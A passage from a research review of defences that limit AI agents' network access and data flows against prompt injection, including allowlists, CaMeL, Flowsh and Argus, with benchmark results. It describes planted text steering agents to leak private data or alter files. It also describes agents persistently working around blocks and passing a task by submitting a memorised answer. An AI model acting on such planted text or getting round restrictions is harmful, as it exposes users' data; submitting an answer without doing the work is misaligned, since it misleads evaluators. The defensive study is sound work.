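OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode. It also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, including the setting that gives Codex access to the internet. Users can read about the risk before they turn the feature on, so they aren't interrupted at every request, but they have to decide without knowing what the agent will later try to send.

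## Tests of agents working under enforced restrictions

A restriction that stops unintended requests may also stop useful ones. Few studies measure both effects, and the most detailed study of how restrictions hinder useful work includes no attacks.

### What a 205-domain allowlist cost coding agents

In *Permission Denied* (August 2026), researchers at Accomplish AI tested 12 models, each paired with agent software, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three policies. The first policy gave the agent administrator rights and open internet access, and the second removed only the administrator rights. The third and strictest also sent all traffic through a proxy that allowed 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and tightened privileges further.

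The agents were not told about the rules, and when the proxy refused a request, the agent received only an ordinary error. The table shows the share of tasks completed for six of the models and the average for all 12.

| Model | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Strictest policy | Change in cost, strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | +167% |
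| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | +19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | +35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | +21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | +16% |
| Average of all 12 | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | +41% |

Every model completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Most of the average drop in task completion came from removing administrator rights while the network was still open. Adding the allowlist and the other restrictions lowered completion by only another two points. This suggests that the allowlist did little to reduce completion of these tasks, but the researchers never tested it alone, and some tasks that failed without administrator rights might also have failed with only the allowlist.

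The researchers also checked which outside hosts the tasks' standard solutions used. Of the 30 domains they found, 21 were not on the allowlist. The network rule alone made only one task impossible, because it needed a file available only from Hugging Face. For the others, an agent could get equivalent software or data from a permitted host. Agents still passed the impossible task in 13 trials by submitting the right number without the file, possibly because the models had memorised that number.

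An allowlist suits coding unusually well because programmers get most of their software from a few large sites. It would probably hinder open-ended web research more.

### What agents did when the proxy refused them

Under the strictest policy, the proxy refused at least one network request in 500 of the 2,051 trials with complete records. Those trials averaged 10.5 refusals, and about 62% of all network refusals were for destinations the proxy had already refused. Some of these repeat attempts were probably automatic, since package installers often retry on their own.

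The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy. It almost always tried to work around the block by building tools from source code or finding substitute data. Its median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. It still succeeded 84% of the time on one task, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%.

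This persistence helps when an agent is doing what its user wants. If planted text had given the agent another goal, it might look for ways around the restrictions just as persistently. The study didn't test this, because it measured the drawbacks of the restrictions and not what they stopped.

### Following the data instead of judging the destination

A host allowlist checks only where a request is going, but the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on what the agent has already read. Information-flow control, an older idea from computer security, accounts for this by labeling data and carrying the labels along as programs use it.

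One label records whether the data came from a trusted source, and another records who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result counts as untrusted if any piece was untrusted. If $R_i$ is the set of parties allowed to read piece $i$, only parties in every set may read the result:

$$R = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

A common rule then allows a request to destination $d$ if

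$$\text{all the data came from trusted sources} \quad\text{or}\quad d \in R$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a private design document with published research. The agent can visit any site if it has read only the research papers, because it has nothing private to reveal, or only the design document, because no stranger has influenced it. Once it has read both, the software blocks requests to sites that aren't entitled to see the design. This applies Willison's lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and outside communication to each request.

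Under the rule, an agent that has read only trusted material could still send private data to the wrong place by mistake. Operators can remove the exception for trusted data, but this will block more harmless requests.

### CaMeL and the cost of planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, an influential early use of this idea for AI agents. One model writes a program to carry out the user's request before it sees any outside text. A special interpreter then runs the program, tracks where its data came from and checks each tool call against a policy, according to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026). Planted text therefore can't rewrite the plan, much as it couldn't reach the planner in the split agent from *The Framing Gap*.

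The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output without seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the planner needed a full description of each tool's output format to be reasonably useful. The researchers consider writing these descriptions a modest amount of work that a developer does once for each set of tools. That seems fair for a calendar or a bank account, but web pages have no common format.

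*Permission Denied* summarises CaMeL's original evaluation as a drop of several percentage points in completed tasks and 2.8 times as many tokens.

### Flowsh: labels for everything a command touches

CaMeL-style systems work best with tools whose effects are clear in advance, such as one that sends an email. A shell command is harder to judge because it can start other programs that read files and contact servers. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) describes a shell that labels data while a command runs. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft.

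Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox. A kernel monitor records which files the command opens, and a proxy records which sites it contacts. Flowsh combines the labels of these files and sites with the label of what the agent had already read. The proxy checks the combined label before forwarding any request, even one that only reads a page, because a request can't be taken back once a server has received it. Flowsh also saves labels with files, so private data keeps its private label if the agent writes it to a file and opens that file in a later session.

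The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on Terminal-Bench and on 17 office tasks of their own, such as planning a week from messages and calendar entries. They built 19 attacks into the office tasks, eight to send private data to the attacker's server and 11 to alter protected files.

The researchers assumed that once the planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model produced. No wording could give an attacker more control over the model than that, so the results don't depend on how well GPT-6.2 Sol resists planted instructions. The table shows what happened when nobody was available to approve blocked actions.

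| Restriction | Office tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Typical allowlists for hosts and files | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Package sites only, no file changes | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Simple labels that treat all shell output as private and untrusted | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

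Flowsh completed the most tasks of the three options that stopped every attack, but the typical allowlist, based on settings from Claude Code, completed more office tasks than Flowsh did. The allowlist's three failures were all in one attack that altered a file, so it stopped every attempt to send data out. However, no attack tried to pass data through a permitted service, as was also true of the eBay experiment by Lan and colleagues.

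The allowlist also reduced task completion more here than in *Permission Denied*, lowering the completion rate for office tasks by about 18 points. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the failures under the allowlist to blocked network access. The two results are compatible because office work needed hosts that weren't on a list designed for programmers.

Flowsh failed only on tasks where data theft was possible. It completed all 24 runs that didn't combine private and untrusted data, but only six of the 27 that did. When an approver could permit blocked actions, it completed 21 of those 27.

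That approver was ideal, denying every action the attack had influenced and approving everything else. With this approver, Flowsh completed 88.2% of office tasks, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task. Another system had no restrictions but asked about every action it couldn't guarantee. It completed 96.1%, with 6.7 requests per completed task. Fewer requests should reduce approval fatigue, and in 39 of 45 attacks Flowsh's first request was about the attack. But the testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the information Flowsh can show people helps them make better decisions.

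Flowsh also made completed tasks take 17% to 34% longer and use 17% to 55% more tokens. When approvals were available, 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench happened because it stops background programs when a command ends.

The protection also depends on correct labels. Flowsh gives one label to everything from a host, so a trusted page on GitHub gets the same label as a stranger's. In the tests, it treated package repositories as trusted, although many accept software from the public. An operator who lists a shared service as a permitted reader could recreate the weakness that let data out through Superhuman and Claude Cowork.

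### Argus: a kernel defence that asks a model

Kashyap and colleagues designed Argus, another defence from November 2026 that also works in the kernel. It compares what an agent's programs do with what the user asked for. Argus first lists the files and hosts named in the user's request, then observes the agent's programs as they open files, start other programs and use the network.

When a program tries to send data, Argus holds the request and releases it if the user named the host or the host is on an allowlist. The allowlist doesn't apply to programs that have read sensitive data, such as a password file. Argus also holds some changes to files, including deletions of files that existed before the session.

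If these rules neither allow nor reject an action, a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, checks whether the action fits the user's task. Argus stops only the program responsible for a rejected action, so the agent can try something else.

The researchers tested Argus with real shell commands and imitation online services. They ran each attack scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked in any run.

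| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with Argus | Harmless tasks that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The attack rates cover 111 scenarios and exclude 15 others in which the attacker tried and failed to shut Argus down. The paper reports a lower rate for GPT-5.1 with Argus, 38.9%, but it includes those 15 scenarios in that figure and not in the 97.3%.

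Argus reduced successful attacks on every model and lowered users' task completion by only 0.7 points on average. It was much less effective against attacks that resembled ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, search results contained text meant to redirect information. With Argus on, the attack still succeeded in 12 of these on GPT-5.1, 10 on Sonnet 4.6 and 9 on GLM-5.2. The kernel can hold every request, but in such cases a language model, which can make mistakes, decides whether to release it.

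Most of the attacks weren't adaptive. Only six scenarios probed Argus's own rules, and three of them succeeded on every model except Opus 4.7. The 95% Wilson interval for three successes out of six is 19% to 81%, so the test provides little evidence of how well Argus would withstand a determined attacker.

False alarms were also uneven. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised an alarm on all five harmless tasks in the web-page group, although the agent usually finished its work anyway. Five tasks is a small sample, but these are the closest in this test to research on the open web.

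The researchers also tested CaMeL with GPT-5.1. CaMeL stopped 54.8% of 126 attacks and Argus stopped 61.1%, a difference of only eight attacks. The agent completed 77.0% of user tasks under CaMeL and 98.2% under Argus. Fifteen of the attacks were in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design, and Argus stopped only one of those. The agent also worked entirely through shell commands, which CaMeL wasn't built to analyse. The comparison, by the designers of a rival system, is therefore weak evidence of how well CaMeL handles the tasks it was meant for.

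A kernel can enforce a simpler rule without relying on a model's judgment. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (November 2026) describes running AgentDojo's banking and Slack tests on seL4, a small operating-system kernel, with the agent given only certain functions. Under attack, the agent made 2,095 attempts to call functions it hadn't been given, and the kernel refused them all. This confirms that an operator can reliably withhold tools that a task doesn't need. The tools were simulated, so none of the refused calls would have sent a real network request.

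### One paper out of 39

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) reviewed 39 papers and sorted them into 17 categories, with only one paper under network egress control. That paper describes a filter for messages between agents, which also limits how much detail an agent sends out. It doesn't test a host allowlist.

The count understates the amount of relevant work. Rashidi looked for research on securing the systems that agents, mainly coding agents, run in, and acknowledges that the search wasn't exhaustive. Each paper could be in only one category, so a sandbox that restricts a browser agent's web requests was counted only under isolation. The review also came out before *Permission Denied*, Flowsh and Argus. The review is reasonable evidence that few researchers had made outgoing traffic their main subject by mid-2026, but it doesn't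 show that only one had studied it.

In the review, Rashidi also compared the papers on isolation with those on access control and found none that tested the two approaches against each other on a shared benchmark. Researchers mostly tested their own defence against attacks they had written. They also assumed that the rules were written correctly, which wasn't true of several allowlists described earlier.

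### What a convincing test would need

The three main studies each provide part of a good test.

| Study | Models | Attacks | Network | Costs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Permission Denied* | 12, including Claude Opus 5 | None | Real internet through a proxy | Completion and money |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-6.2 Sol | Attacker controls the model's output | Real proxy, with imitation services in the attack tests | Completion, approvals, time and tokens |
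| Kashyap and colleagues | Four, including Claude Opus 4.7 | Mostly fixed, six adaptive scenarios | Real shell and kernel, with imitation services | Completion, false alarms and start-up time |

A convincing test would use current models and let the attacker respond to the defence. For example, *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter cut the success rate of fixed attacks to zero, but generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

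To adapt their attacks to an egress restriction, testers should know the rules and have ordinary accounts on the permitted services, as well as rewording the planted text, because real allowlists have been weak where they permit such services. If testers used Flowsh's method of giving the attacker control of the model, they wouldn't have to find wording that works and could concentrate on faults in the rules and the software that enforces them.

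Tests should use a network realistic enough to expose faults involving name lookups, redirects and link previews, which a mock tool doesn't have. Testers can run their own servers and use made-up secrets, but they should record traffic both where it leaves the agent's system and where it arrives.

The tasks should require the open web, including sites the operator couldn't have listed in advance, and should leave some decisions to the agent. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The planted text mustn't make the task impossible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information the agent needs, such as the details of a bill it has to pay. On such tasks, a defence can appear to reduce usefulness even though no agent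 could have finished.

Finally, testers should compare several restrictions on the same tasks and report the drawbacks of each, with real people handling any approvals. None of these studies tested an exact-URL check like OpenAI's, so there is no direct comparison between it and an allowlist or data labels.

Such a comparison would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ between two completion rates near $p$, at the usual 5% significance level, testers need roughly

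$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent runs of each restriction. For a five-point difference between rates near 60%, that is about 1,500 runs each, compared with 51 per restriction in Flowsh's office tests. Using the same tasks for every restriction would reduce the number, because differences in difficulty between tasks would largely cancel out.
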